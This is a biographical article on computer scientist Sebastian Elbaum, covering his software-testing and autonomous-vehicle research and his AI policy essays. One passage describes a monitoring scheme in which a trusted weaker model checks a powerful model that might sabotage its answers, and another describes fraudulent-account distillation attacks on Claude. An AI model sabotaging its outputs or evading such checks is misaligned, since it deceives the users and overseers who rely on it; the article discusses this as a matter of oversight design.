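# Sebastian Elbaum: from software testing to AI policy

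## Who is Sebastian Elbaum, and what path did his career take?

Sebastian Elbaum is an Argentine-American computer scientist and a professor at the University of Virginia. He has spent most of his career in software testing, looking for faults in programs and, later, in drones and self-driving cars. In 2024 he became the first technologist-in-residence at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US foreign-policy think tank. He has since written for policy readers about artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and military planning.

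The most likely explanation for that turn is the kind of machine he was already testing. By the time he went to Washington, he had spent more than ten years working on robots and about five on the neural networks that many robots now use to interpret sensor data. Armed forces buy similar machines, and an officer who has to rely on one must judge, as a tester does, what it will do in conditions that nobody has tried. Elbaum (2025) describes his role at CFR as "connecting autonomous systems and AI with policy in national security".

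### Three terms

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. The choice of inputs matters because nobody can try them all. A routine that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion tests a second. Ebert, Bajaj and Weyrich (2022) write in *Testing Software Systems* that testing accounts for most of the money spent over a product's life, and that adaptive and AI-driven software needs new test methods.

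An autonomous system is a machine, such as a drone or a self-driving car, that senses its surroundings and acts without step-by-step human commands. Its inputs depend on conditions around it, such as glare and gusts of wind, so a tester cannot list them in advance like the values that a web form accepts.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. It builds the reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many prompts also have no single correct answer, so a tester has nothing simple to compare the output with.

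### Córdoba and Idaho

Elbaum earned a degree in systems engineering from the Universidad Católica de Córdoba in Argentina and, in about 1999, a PhD from the University of Idaho. He was still presenting work with an Idaho affiliation in April 1999, and he began teaching in Nebraska later that year.

His co-author at Idaho was John Munson, who worked on software measurement. Their earliest joint papers in dblp's bibliography, *Sebastian G. Elbaum*, date from 1998 and deal with "code churn", the amount of code that changes between versions of a program, and how those changes introduce faults. They then began measuring programs as they ran. In *Intrusion Detection Through Dynamic Software Measurement*, Elbaum and Munson (1999) built profiles of a system's normal behavior, using the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system as their test case. An intruder disturbs the profile by making the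 system do things outside its normal activity. They reported that they could detect very subtle shifts in real time, and they patented a version of the idea (Munson and Elbaum, *Dynamic software system intrusion detection*).

A second line of work with Munson appeared in 2000, after Elbaum had moved to Nebraska. Airliners carry a crash-protected flight data recorder so that investigators can reconstruct the last moments before an accident. In *Investigating software failures with a software black box*, Elbaum and Munson (2000) proposed the equivalent for programs, motivated by the software that flies aircraft. Their recorder captures the essentials of what a program does as it runs. After a failure, a second step uses the recording to reconstruct scenarios that may have led to the failure.

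The companion paper describes the shortcomings of existing tools, many of which worked only in controlled environments, interfered heavily with the program under study, or assumed that an engineer could reproduce the failure. Elbaum and Munson (2000) designed the tool in *Software Black Box* to run inside the working system instead. These papers came so soon after Elbaum's doctorate that it probably also dealt with how to measure a program in use and learn from the measurements why it fails.

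### Nebraska, 1999 to 2018

Elbaum spent nearly two decades at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. He soon began publishing with Gregg Rothermel on regression testing, the practice of re-running tests after a program changes to see whether the change broke anything. Running a large collection of tests after every edit can take too long, so much of this early work was about which tests to run first.

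He co-founded two laboratories there. Research at the E2 Software Engineering Lab covered how to test programs, analyse them and monitor them in use. His papers from those years also cover "end-user programmers", people with no training in software engineering who write small programs, such as macros that automate steps on a web page, and need help getting them right.

The Nimbus Robotics Lab's projects used drones outdoors, often for ecologists and land managers. With the roboticist Carrick Detweiler, Elbaum worked on a drone that collects water samples, on measuring crop height from the air, and on a small aircraft that lights prescribed fires, which are set deliberately to control vegetation. He also co-founded Drone Amplified, a company that develops drone payloads. The work was a change for Elbaum, who had so far studied faults in code. A fault in a drone's software can cause a crash,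 and it may show up only in wind, or when one part of the program uses metres and another uses feet.

Elbaum's work already reached beyond engineering in 2018, when he, Detweiler and two colleagues reported on what shapes public support for drones. Support depended on the purpose of the flight, the trustworthiness of the user and the framing, but not on the word used for the machine.

Before CFR, Elbaum spent sabbaticals at Google in Mountain View, Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in Pisa and University College London. Joint papers give a rough idea of his work with each. From 2007 he wrote with David Rosenblum, then at University College London, largely about mobile applications that adapt to their surroundings and the faults specific to them. He also began publishing with Antonia Bertolino of CNR that year, mainly on monitoring and testing services that one program offers to another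 over a network. The Google papers, published in 2014 and 2015, examined the errors that stopped the company's programmers from building their code and the ways they searched for code. Another, written with a Google engineer, applied regression testing to a setting where developers submit changes all day. This access, which is hard for university researchers to get, let him check ideas about testing against industrial-scale software.

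In 2015 Nebraska made him a Willa Cather/Charles Bessey Professor. The university set up these professorships in 2001 for full professors with exceptional records of scholarship or creative activity (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2018). Holders may take the name of either Cather, the novelist, or Bessey, a botanist who taught at the university. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln notice *Professor Sebastian Elbaum named Willa Cather/Charles Bessey Professor*, his department credited him with 25 journal articles and 58 conference papers and singled out his mentoring of students. It also mentioned his CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of academic computer science. The NSF gives CAREER awards to early-career faculty who show promise in both research and teaching. Elbaum attributes this and his other prizes mostly to empirical studies of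 testing and program analysis, and to the automated techniques that came out of them.

### Virginia, from 2018

Elbaum moved to the University of Virginia in 2018. Matthew Dwyer, who chaired the Nebraska department and had written papers with him since 2006, made the same move that year, according to Science Codex. Dwyer specializes in verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to show that a program has some property, whereas testing samples the program's behaviour. Much of what they have published together since combines the two approaches.

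At Virginia, Elbaum co-founded the Laboratory for Engineering Safe Software (LESS Lab), which he still co-leads. He describes its focus as building safe autonomous systems. Many of these systems now include parts that engineers train on data instead of programming by hand. These parts are hard to test because a neural network computes its decisions from millions of numbers that no one wrote and few can interpret, whereas in an ordinary program a tester can read the line that determines when to brake.

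His publication list shows that he moved into AI gradually. He first published on robots in 2012 and on checking neural networks in 2019. His first paper involving an LLM, on whether a driving system is operating within the conditions its makers designed it for, came out in 2024, the year he joined CFR. His technical work on language models was therefore recent when he began writing about them for policymakers, though he had worked with drones and learned perception for much longer.

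Elbaum was the Anita Jones Professor of Computer Science at Virginia in 2021, and he still used that title in his biography from about 2025. By June 2026 he had reportedly become Quarles Professor. He is also an Amazon Scholar, the company's title for academics who work with it while keeping their university posts. According to *Sebastian Elbaum*, his staff profile at the Council on Foreign Relations, in June 2026 he was the council's adjunct senior fellow for emerging computing technologies and had written more than 150 scientific papers.

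### Fellowships

Two professional societies have made Elbaum a fellow. The first was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide engineering body. In December 2020, the IEEE Computer Society (2020) listed him among the fellows for 2021 "for contributions of testing techniques for evolving systems". An evolving system is software that its developers keep changing, and regression testing exists to handle those changes. The IEEE made 282 members fellows that year. The IEEE requires a fellow's work to have technical merit and to have brought "significant value to society".

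The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, then named him a fellow in its class of 2022 for his work on the analysis and testing of "evolving systems and robotic systems". Fewer than one in a hundred ACM members are fellows. The ACM had earlier named him a Distinguished Scientist, which his faculty page at Virginia, *Sebastian Elbaum*, mentions without a date.

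Both honours were for engineering and came before his work at CFR. They are good evidence that his peers trust his judgement on testing software and robots, but they aren't evidence either way about his judgement on military strategy.

### Service to the field

Elbaum was program chair of the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis in 2007 and program co-chair of a symposium on empirical software engineering in 2008. In 2015 he was program co-chair of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Florence, the leading general conference in the field. Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, where reviewers judge full papers and reject most of them. The program chair of a large conference therefore has a job close to that of a journal editor, recruiting reviewers, settling their disagreements and deciding which papers to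 accept.

He then chaired the ICSE steering committee until 2019. A steering committee handles a conference's long-term planning, such as where it goes next, who will run it and how reviewing should work. Elbaum published three short reports on the state of the conference during his term. He has also been co-editor of the journal *Information and Software Technology* and an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, where he would have managed the peer review of submissions.

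After he gave up the chair, he continued with more routine duties. At ICSE 2023, he reviewed papers, mentored students and chaired a session on developing "AI-intensive systems", according to Researchr.

On July 1, 2024, Elbaum joined the council of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association, a North American body for computing departments and laboratories. The council has 20 members, who serve three-year terms (Jean-Charles, 2024, *CCC Extends Warm Welcome to New Council Members*), so his runs to the middle of 2027. The CCC brings researchers together to debate long-range problems and agree on which ones deserve attention, then works with funding bodies to turn the results into programmes (Jean-Charles, 2024, *CCC Welcomes New Leadership and Council Members*). Elbaum began this work, advising on which computing research the country should fund, in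 the same year that he started advising a foreign-policy audience on what computing can do.

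## What did he contribute to the testing of software and robots?

Elbaum became known for his work on the time and labor that regression testing takes, which means re-running tests after a program changes. A long-lived program can have thousands of tests, because programmers keep adding them and rarely delete any. Each test takes machine time, and some need a person to set up equipment or read the output. If the full set takes two days and the test that exposes a new fault runs last, the programmer learns of the fault two days late, after building more code on top of it.

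Test case prioritization orders tests so that those most likely to reveal faults run early. If time runs out halfway, the team has probably found more faults than it would have in an arbitrary order. Prioritization keeps all the tests, whereas a team that skips some to save time can miss the faults they would have found.

### Scoring the order of tests

With Gregg Rothermel, then at Oregon State University, Elbaum scored each order by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n tests and m faults, the formula is

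APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

where TF₁ is the position of the first test that reveals fault 1, and so on. Suppose a program has five tests and two faults. If the tests in positions 4 and 5 reveal the faults, the score is 1 − 9/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. If the same two tests run in positions 1 and 2, it is 1 − 3/10 + 1/10 = 0.8. The best possible score with five tests is 0.9, when the very first test reveals both faults.

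Computing APFD requires knowing the faults in advance, so the metric is useful for comparing methods in a study but not for guiding a live project. It also gives a one-second test the same weight as a one-hour test, and a spelling mistake the same weight as a crash. Elbaum and his co-authors soon published a version that weights tests by cost and faults by severity.

In *Test case prioritization*, Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel (2002) compared 18 ways of ordering tests on eight programs, with a random order and the best possible order as yardsticks. A typical method starts with the test that runs the most lines of code, then repeatedly adds the test that runs the most lines not yet reached. Some methods counted whole functions instead of lines, which takes less bookkeeping. Others gave extra weight to functions whose complexity and recent changes made faults more likely, a measure that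 grew out of Elbaum's work with Munson.

Most of the methods found faults sooner than a random order did. Counting lines worked somewhat better than counting functions, but the difference was small enough that counting functions, which takes less work, could still make sense. The weighting for likely faults helped less than they had expected. Seven of the eight programs were only a few hundred lines long, with faults that people had planted by hand, so the experiments alone were weak evidence about industrial software. Three case studies on larger programs, including the Unix tools grep and flex, provided some of the missing evidence.

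In a 2014 study with John Penix of Google, Elbaum and Rothermel ordered tests by their history alone. Google's programmers change the code so often that a record of which lines each test runs goes out of date almost at once. The method moves a group of tests up the queue if it failed recently or hasn't run for some time, and new tests also go to the front. On a sample of more than 3.5 million results from 30 days at Google, it revealed failures sooner. The three also released the data, and other researchers have since tried their own methods on it.

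In 2018, however, Jingjing Liang, Elbaum and Rothermel wrote that reordering groups of tests in such settings had not brought substantial improvements, and they proposed ordering the code changes waiting to be tested instead. This makes sense when changes arrive faster than the machines can test them, because a faulty change may then spend longer in the queue than in testing.

### The award-winning papers

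Elbaum's 2018 Test of Time award from FSE, a leading software engineering conference, was almost certainly for *Differential Symbolic Execution*, which he presented there in 2008 with Suzette Person, Matthew Dwyer and Corina Păsăreanu. Păsăreanu also lists a 2018 Test of Time award from FSE. The paper also deals with changing programs, but through analysis instead of testing. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols, such as "age", instead of specific values, and works out the result for every case at once. The 2008 method does this for the old and new versions of a program and compares the results. If a programmer changes a discount from "over 65" to "65 or over", the analysis reports that the two versions differ only at age 65. Large programs have too many cases for a complete analysis, so the method reduces the work by skipping code that the two versions share.

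Elbaum also lists five distinguished-paper awards from the ACM's software engineering group, giving the conference and year but not the titles. dblp shows only one paper of his at each of three of those conferences, so those papers probably won. The 2012 paper, with Pingyu Zhang, describes a way to test error-handling code by deliberately making files and network connections fail during existing tests. The 2013 paper, with Rahul Purandare and Dwyer, describes a way to reduce the overhead of monitoring a program for broken rules.

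The 2016 winning paper is the most critical of Elbaum's own field. Eric Rizzi, Elbaum and Dwyer made six routine improvements to KLEE, a popular research tool for symbolic execution, which made it about ten times faster. They then re-examined papers that had built on the slower version or compared their work with it. By their count, 27 percent of the papers that depended on KLEE had conclusions open to question.

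### When software moves a machine

In most of this work, tests were easy to repeat because the same program gives the same output for the same input. A drone never gets exactly the same input twice, partly because its sensors are noisy. The tester also has to decide what counts as a pass, which is harder for "fly safely over the lake" than for adding two numbers.

The water-sampling drone that Elbaum, Carrick Detweiler and colleagues presented in 2013 had several of these problems at once. It hovers low over a lake, lowers a tube and pumps up three 20-millilitre samples. Height readings from satellite positioning can be off by several metres and ultrasonic sensors struggle over moving water, so the software has to compare several readings. Nearly all the properties the researchers measured in the drone's samples matched those of samples that people had collected in the usual way.

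In the same year, Elbaum, Detweiler and Hengle Jiang published a method for catching robot failures early. Their software monitors the messages between a robot's parts during good flights, infers patterns that always hold, and raises an alarm when a later flight breaks one. Elbaum had used much the same idea in the 1990s to detect intruders in Linux.

The aircraft that lights prescribed fires led to Drone Amplified, a company that CRA credits Elbaum with co-founding. The aircraft carries plastic spheres about the size of table-tennis balls. It injects each one with a liquid just before dropping it, so that the chemical inside soon catches fire. If the aircraft is in the wrong place or drops a sphere at the wrong time, it could start a fire outside the planned area.

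Robot software can also contain errors in physical units. Ordinary programming languages treat distances and durations as plain numbers, so a program can add metres to seconds without triggering an error. John-Paul Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) built a tool that finds such mistakes without extra work from the programmer. Many robots use a shared library of message formats in which, for example, a speed is always in metres per second. The tool tracks these known units through the program's arithmetic and flags any step that combines them incorrectly. It found inconsistencies in 11 percent of 213 open-source systems, and 87 percent of its high-confidence warnings were correct.

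The group found that programmers are bad at labeling the units themselves. In an experiment with 71 programmers, participants chose the right unit for a variable only 51 percent of the time, and a correct answer took them 136 seconds on average. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73 percent, while a wrong one lowered it to 28 percent. An unreliable automatic assistant could therefore reduce accuracy overall.

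### Altering real LiDAR scans

At Virginia the main difficulty became perception, the part of the software that turns sensor data into objects. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan tested it by altering real camera images. They describe the drawbacks of two other methods. Labeling real images by hand costs so much that test sets stay small. A simulator labels its images automatically, but these differ from real ones, and a system's mistakes on them may not occur on the road.

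Garrett Christian, Trey Woodlief and Elbaum extended the approach to LiDAR at ICSE 2023. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The perception system then labels each point as road, car, person and so on.

The method starts from a real scan that people have already labelled. It changes the scene, for example by removing a car or adding one from another scan. The result has to remain physically plausible. A distant car returns fewer points than a near one, so the method keeps an added car at its original distance from the sensor and only rotates it around the sensor. It also deletes the points behind the car, since the car would block the laser. The perception system then labels both the original and the altered scan. The correct labels for the altered scan follow from the original labels and the change, so the method can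 flag cases where the system does much worse on the altered scan.

The researchers generated more than 50,000 tests for five perception systems and found errors that could have real consequences on the road, with few false alarms. But the method only rearranges recorded data, so the tests include heavy snow or an overturned lorry only if the recordings do. A wrong label also doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because the car may correct it in the next scan.

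Elbaum has also worked on proving properties of neural networks. DNNV, which he published with David Shriver and Dwyer in 2021, translates between the formats of different proof tools. With it, the share of existing benchmark problems that the tools could accept rose from 30 to 74 percent. For networks that drive cars, the obstacle is stating what to prove. An engineer can express "small changes in brightness must not change the steering by more than two degrees" in terms of pixels, but nobody can express "stop for pedestrians" that way.

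### Checking traffic rules through scene graphs

Elbaum's group deals with this obstacle by writing rules about objects instead of pixels. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2024) introduced the Scene Graph Safety Monitor (SGSM) in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*. A scene graph is a network with a node for each object in view and a link for each relation, such as "this car is in lane 3" or "this stop sign controls lane 3".

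Take the rule that a car must stop at a stop sign. At each moment SGSM reads two facts from the graph: whether a stop sign controls the car's lane (hasStop) and whether the car is standing still (isStopped). The rule then links those facts over time:

G((¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X(hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop)))

G means "always", X "at the next step" and U "until". The formula means that whenever a stop sign starts to control the lane, it must keep controlling it until the car has stopped. Because of the last part, "G hasStop", a car doesn't violate the rule if its run ends before it has passed the sign. SGSM turns the formula into a machine with four states and updates it at each step. If the car leaves the sign's control without stopping, the machine enters the violation state.

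The researchers took nine rules from Virginia's driving laws and best practices. Three of the rules needed a numerical limit, such as how long a car may take to clear a junction, and the researchers tried three limits for each, which made 15 monitors in total. They ran three of the top-ranked driving systems from a competition in the CARLA simulator on ten routes each. Checking each of the 30 runs with all 15 monitors gave 450 results, of which 188 were violations. The systems broke the stop-sign rule on 22 of the runs.

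Not all of these violations were bad driving. One rule forbids stopping without a reason, and the cars broke it on 17 runs. The researchers judged only nine of those stops unjustifiable. In four others the car had stopped for a vehicle just beyond the seven metres the rule allowed, and in the last four a traffic light was changing from red. The law gives no distance, only the phrase "reasonable and prudent", so whoever writes the formula has to choose a number.

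The first version of SGSM counted only the first violation of each rule on a run. In *The SGSM framework*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) added a way to reset the monitor after a violation. With the same number of rules, driving systems and runs, the new version found almost 1,400 separate violations, the longest of which lasted 9.25 minutes. Measuring duration distinguishes a car that briefly drifts over a line from one that stays there, an important difference when judging the danger.

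A later version can track a particular vehicle over time, which is necessary for checking who reached a junction first. In *Scene Flow Specifications*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues could express 110 of the 114 Virginia traffic rules that apply to a self-driving car. A person still has to translate each rule into logic. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) proposes specifying the required situation as a graph and comparing it with the one the car observes, but its comparison method is not yet suitable for use while the car is driving.

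The bigger gap is between simulation and real driving. SGSM's first study took the positions of all objects directly from CARLA, so its graphs contained no perception errors. A real car has to build the graph from camera and LiDAR data, and if its software misses a stop sign, the monitor won't detect that the car failed to stop. Woodlief's 2025 dissertation under Elbaum, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, describes the picture that current perception software builds as either inaccurate or incomplete. The dissertation's sponsors included research offices of the US Army and Air Force and a laboratory of the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

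### Situations that rarely arise

A monitor also can't detect a violation if the situation the rule covers never comes up. For example, a car can't fail to give way to an ambulance on a route without ambulances. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), which has the strongest result in Elbaum's 2026 papers, addresses this problem by starting from the rule and building the situations in which it applies.

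For a rule about overtaking a bicycle, the car must first be behind the bicycle and later in front of it. STADA lists the distinct ways this can happen, draws each as a graph, and sets up a matching starting scene in CARLA. It then plans routes for all the vehicles. During the run, it speeds up other vehicles that fall behind the test car and slows down those that get ahead, because most traffic rules apply only at close range.

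The rules in the study allowed 15 physically possible situations, and STADA produced 12 of them with each of two driving systems. The best alternative, which scattered ten times as many vehicles at random, produced five. STADA produced as many with about a sixth of the simulations. Another method used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write the scenes, with one attempt per rule. Only three of its eight programs ran, though a current model would probably do better.

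No method could get a car to overtake through the opposing lane, because neither driving system had learned to do it and both stayed behind the vehicle in front. The 80 percent figure also counts only the situations reached and doesn't measure how well the cars behaved in them. All the simulations took place in one virtual town at noon in clear weather.

### From roads to kitchens

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which Elbaum wrote with five others, applies the same kind of logic to robot arms. The team tested seven robot-control AI models on 90 simulated household tasks, with rules such as keeping a stable grip until release and not touching clean dishes after raw food. They counted violations per opportunity, so that a robot doesn't look safe just because it attempts little.

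Robots that completed a task often broke safety rules on the way. In plating and serving, successful attempts had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 across all attempts. The rate was also higher in long tasks than in short ones, at about 0.075 compared with 0.03. On the simpler set of tasks, the more successful models were clearly safer. They tended to be less safe on the harder set, but that trend rests on five models and is not statistically significant.

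Each model tried each task 50 times. Even if a model never failed in 50 attempts, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and the limit would apply only to conditions like those in the test. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their rates apply to other robots. Their monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, but a real kitchen robot would have to estimate these from its own sensors.

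## What did he do at the Council on Foreign Relations, and what policies has he argued for?

Elbaum went to CFR on a fellowship that places one technologist a year among the council's foreign-policy researchers. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation pays for it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Technologist-in-Residence Fellowship*, the post runs for ten months, starting in September 2024, and is meant for people early or midway through their careers, preferably from technology companies. Elbaum was an unusual choice because he had been teaching for 25 years.

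In the University of Virginia's *My sabbatical at CFR*, Elbaum writes that he worked on autonomous weapons, the use of language models in strategic military decisions, and how the United States should plan for competition with China in AI. He also organised roundtables with leaders from the Defense Department and industry, and briefed members of Congress. He has continued to publish on policy since then as an adjunct senior fellow.

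### Explaining AI to a policy audience

On November 12, 2024, two months into the post, Elbaum explained AI to CFR members in a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He asked them to think of an AI model as a function, which takes an input and produces an output. The simplest example is a straight line through some points on a graph. The line has two parameters, and once they are set to fit the known points, the line can predict new ones.

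Recognising a handwritten digit works the same way, but with many more numbers. An image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 brightness values, and the network has thousands of parameters. Training compares the network's prediction with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. An LLM does this with text, predicting the next word. After "I like my coffee with", it might give "sugar" a 45 percent probability and "cream" 40 percent.

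Elbaum then showed the audience a tester's trick. He had asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people work at CFR, and it answered 457. When he asked again from his phone and misspelled several words, it answered between 1,000 and 5,000. Misspellings don't change the size of a staff, so he knew that at least one answer was wrong without knowing the true number. His group tests driving software on the same principle, by altering a LiDAR scan and comparing the results. He advised the audience to ask a model important questions in several ways. That advice still holds, though models have improved greatly since 2024. It doesn't catch errors that a model repeats every time.

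A member of the audience asked about AI at the State Department and the National Security Council. Elbaum warned that he had only two months of policy experience, then said that the uses government agencies listed felt like "2016-2017". He thought the cause was more organisational than technical. Agencies had orders to appoint officials for responsible AI, but they lacked people who knew how to carry the orders out. (He also said that a human in the loop is unrealistic for split-second decisions in war.)

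### A safety agency modelled on the one for cars

Two weeks after the talk, he and Adam Segal, who directs CFR's programme on digital and cyberspace policy, published recommendations for the incoming Trump administration. Donald Trump had promised to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which required risk assessments and standardised testing. In *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration*, Elbaum and Segal nevertheless asked him to create an AI Commission. They argued that the market often rewards the first company to release a product, even if it can't yet show that the product is safe, and that no existing agency had the expertise, money and authority to step in.

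They modeled the commission on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. The commission would inspect AI systems, check that they are good enough for their intended uses, investigate incidents and fine companies whose systems fail. It could also order a recall. A recall is practical when a company runs a model on its own servers, because the company can switch it off or replace it. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone may have downloaded a copy, and the company cannot recall those copies.

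Elbaum and Segal also wanted more money for AI research in universities and federal laboratories. The National Science Foundation spent just over $800 million on AI-related research in 2023, while OpenAI's bill for training and running its models could reach $7 billion in 2024. They feared that universities would lose the ability to train researchers and to judge the technology independently of the companies selling it. Elbaum works at a university and would benefit from such funding, but the point about independence is a good one, because a laboratory that can't afford large experiments has to rely on the companies' own results. Their third recommendation was to secure enough electricity for data centres through faster permits, a better grid and advanced nuclear power.

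### Planning for second place

In the November talk, Elbaum said that China produces far more PhDs than the United States. The following June, he and Segal published "What If China Wins the AI Race?" (Foreign Affairs, 2025), about what Washington should do if it lost its lead. They wrote that the best US models had beaten Chinese ones by double-digit margins in accuracy at the end of 2023, but that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen had since caught up.

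They still wanted the United States to try to stay ahead. But they thought it should also prepare for a world in which Chinese models are better, or at least equally popular, because an industry that can't build on the best models will fall behind. Most of their proposals were ones a software engineer would think of.

One was to make models easy to swap. A company usually writes its application to suit one model and has to rewrite and retest part of it to switch to another. Elbaum and Segal recommended putting a layer of software between the application and the model, so that only the layer has to change. They also wanted the United States to lead work on an international standard for the interfaces through which programs use models. Such a standard would help customers leave American models as easily as Chinese ones, so it would protect users more than it would protect the US industry.

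Another was an "adjudication system" for companies that use a powerful model they don't trust. The system would put each question to that model and to a weaker, trusted one, compare the answers, and warn the user or block an answer that looks wrong. This would be slow and expensive, so it would first be used in areas such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control. Disagreements would be hard to interpret. The two models would disagree if the stronger one were sabotaging its answers, but also when it was right and the weaker one was wrong, which is the reason to use the stronger model in the first place. The method is therefore most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

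They also opposed a blanket ban on sharing American data with Chinese developers. If a Chinese model diagnosed patients much more accurately than any US model, they wrote, American hospitals should use it, even at some risk to patients' privacy. Hospitals could reduce the risk by removing names, replacing sensitive entries with fake ones, or using differential privacy, a mathematical method of sharing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about an individual member.

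### Twelve licence-plate readers

Elbaum returned to the government's own use of AI in August 2025, when he and his CFR research assistant, Maximilian Hippold, wrote *AI in the Federal Government* for the council. Federal agencies had by then listed more than 2,100 uses of AI. Elbaum and Hippold point out that this number is probably too high, because agencies often count systems instead of uses. The Department of Energy had listed one AI-assisted word processor three times.

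They used the Justice Department as their example. It reported 240 AI systems, which by their count had only 100 to 110 distinct uses. Fewer than 5 percent of the systems were available across the department, and almost 70 percent belonged to a single bureau. The department had 12 systems for reading licence plates and nine for transcribing audio and video. An FBI analyst working on one case might need as many as seven AI systems, including three for facial recognition, and would often have to reformat data by hand to move it between them.

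These figures support what Elbaum said about agencies nine months earlier, at least for one department. He and Hippold recommended faster purchasing that the whole organisation can see, and AI that covers a whole workflow instead of one task. They mention that the duplication may reflect organisational boundaries, but they don't discuss what those boundaries protect. Connecting plate readers and facial recognition would speed up investigations, but it would also make people who are not suspects easier to track. A fault in a shared system would also affect every bureau at once.

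MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the department's list had 315 entries in 2025, of which 188 were active. The total was up 31 percent from 240, so the headline figure is apparently based on all entries, the measure Elbaum and Hippold had warned about. They had found that about 70 percent of the 240 systems, or roughly 168, were in operation. If the two counts are comparable, the number in use rose by only about 12 percent.

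### A veto and a risk tax

Elbaum's next essay, "The AI Trilemma", was about regulating the companies that build AI. He wrote it with Sebastian Mallaby, a CFR fellow who wrote a book about the AI company DeepMind, and Foreign Affairs published it in February 2026. The trilemma is that the US government wants to stay ahead of China, protect a worried public and keep innovation going, but these goals conflict. For example, a long safety test before release protects the public but delays the product, which gives a Chinese competitor time to catch up.

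The Council on Foreign Relations lists both Elbaum and Mallaby as the essay's authors, so its views belong to both. Mallaby presented the argument as his own in the Council's June 2026 podcast interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*.

One of those views is doubt about a sudden intelligence explosion, in which an AI model becomes good enough to build a better model, which builds a better one still, until nobody can catch up with the company or country that got there first. On the podcast, Mallaby argued that the race won't end this way because companies and armies adopt new technology slowly. They have to settle who is liable for mistakes and whether customers agree to the use of their data, and they need data centres and power. This is a good argument that a lead in the laboratory doesn't immediately become a lead in the economy. It is weaker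 against the explosion itself, since an AI company that uses its own model for research faces few of these obstacles.

Elbaum and Mallaby would give a regulator a veto over the release of dangerous models. This goes further than the commission Elbaum proposed in 2024. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the highway agency mostly acts after a problem appears. Mallaby compared the new approach to the testing of medicines, which companies can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

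The essay's other main proposal is a risk tax. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spending $1 billion on a model owes a 5 percent tax, or $50 million, which it can offset with $200 million of safety research. Each dollar of research then saves the company 25 cents. A company with no interest in safety would pay the $50 million rather than spend $200 million. The tax would have more effect on a company that already wanted to do the research, since the offset would cut the cost by a quarter. Much would also depend on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer but also easier to sell, and companies would do much of that work anyway.

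The government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. Under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, so it gives no regulator the power to block a release.

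### How distillation works

Three days after that order, Elbaum (2026) published a plan for the Pentagon, *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. Elbaum notes that the US military builds many of its AI systems on commercial frontier models, so it loses much of its advantage if a rival can copy those models cheaply.

Distillation is a way of copying them. The copier sends many prompts to a strong model, the "teacher", saves the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, only its answers, which companies sell access to through an application programming interface (API). The teacher can also write out its reasoning step by step for the student to imitate, or grade the student's attempts. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

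The best public evidence of unauthorised distillation comes from Anthropic, one of the affected companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Elbaum names two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as examples, but the third, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, or 1 percent.

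Elbaum also gets an important example wrong. He writes that Stanford researchers in 2023 distilled Meta's Llama into a student model with similar abilities for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama. According to Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, the teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Meta's LLaMA 7B was the student. They started with 175 examples written by people, had the OpenAI model generate 52,000 more for less than $500, and trained LLaMA on them for three hours, for less than $100.

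The mistake makes copying look cheaper than it was. The $600 covered only the last step. Meta had already paid to train LLaMA on a huge amount of text, and without that training the 52,000 examples would have been of little use. The $82,000 was therefore part of the student model's cost, though Elbaum presents it as the expense that distillation avoided.

Alpaca's similarity to its teacher was also limited. In a blind comparison, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times, but the test covered single requests such as writing an email. Alpaca also made up facts more often than its teacher did. The example shows that a small team can cheaply teach an existing model to answer in the style of a better one, but it is poor evidence about copying the abilities of a frontier model.

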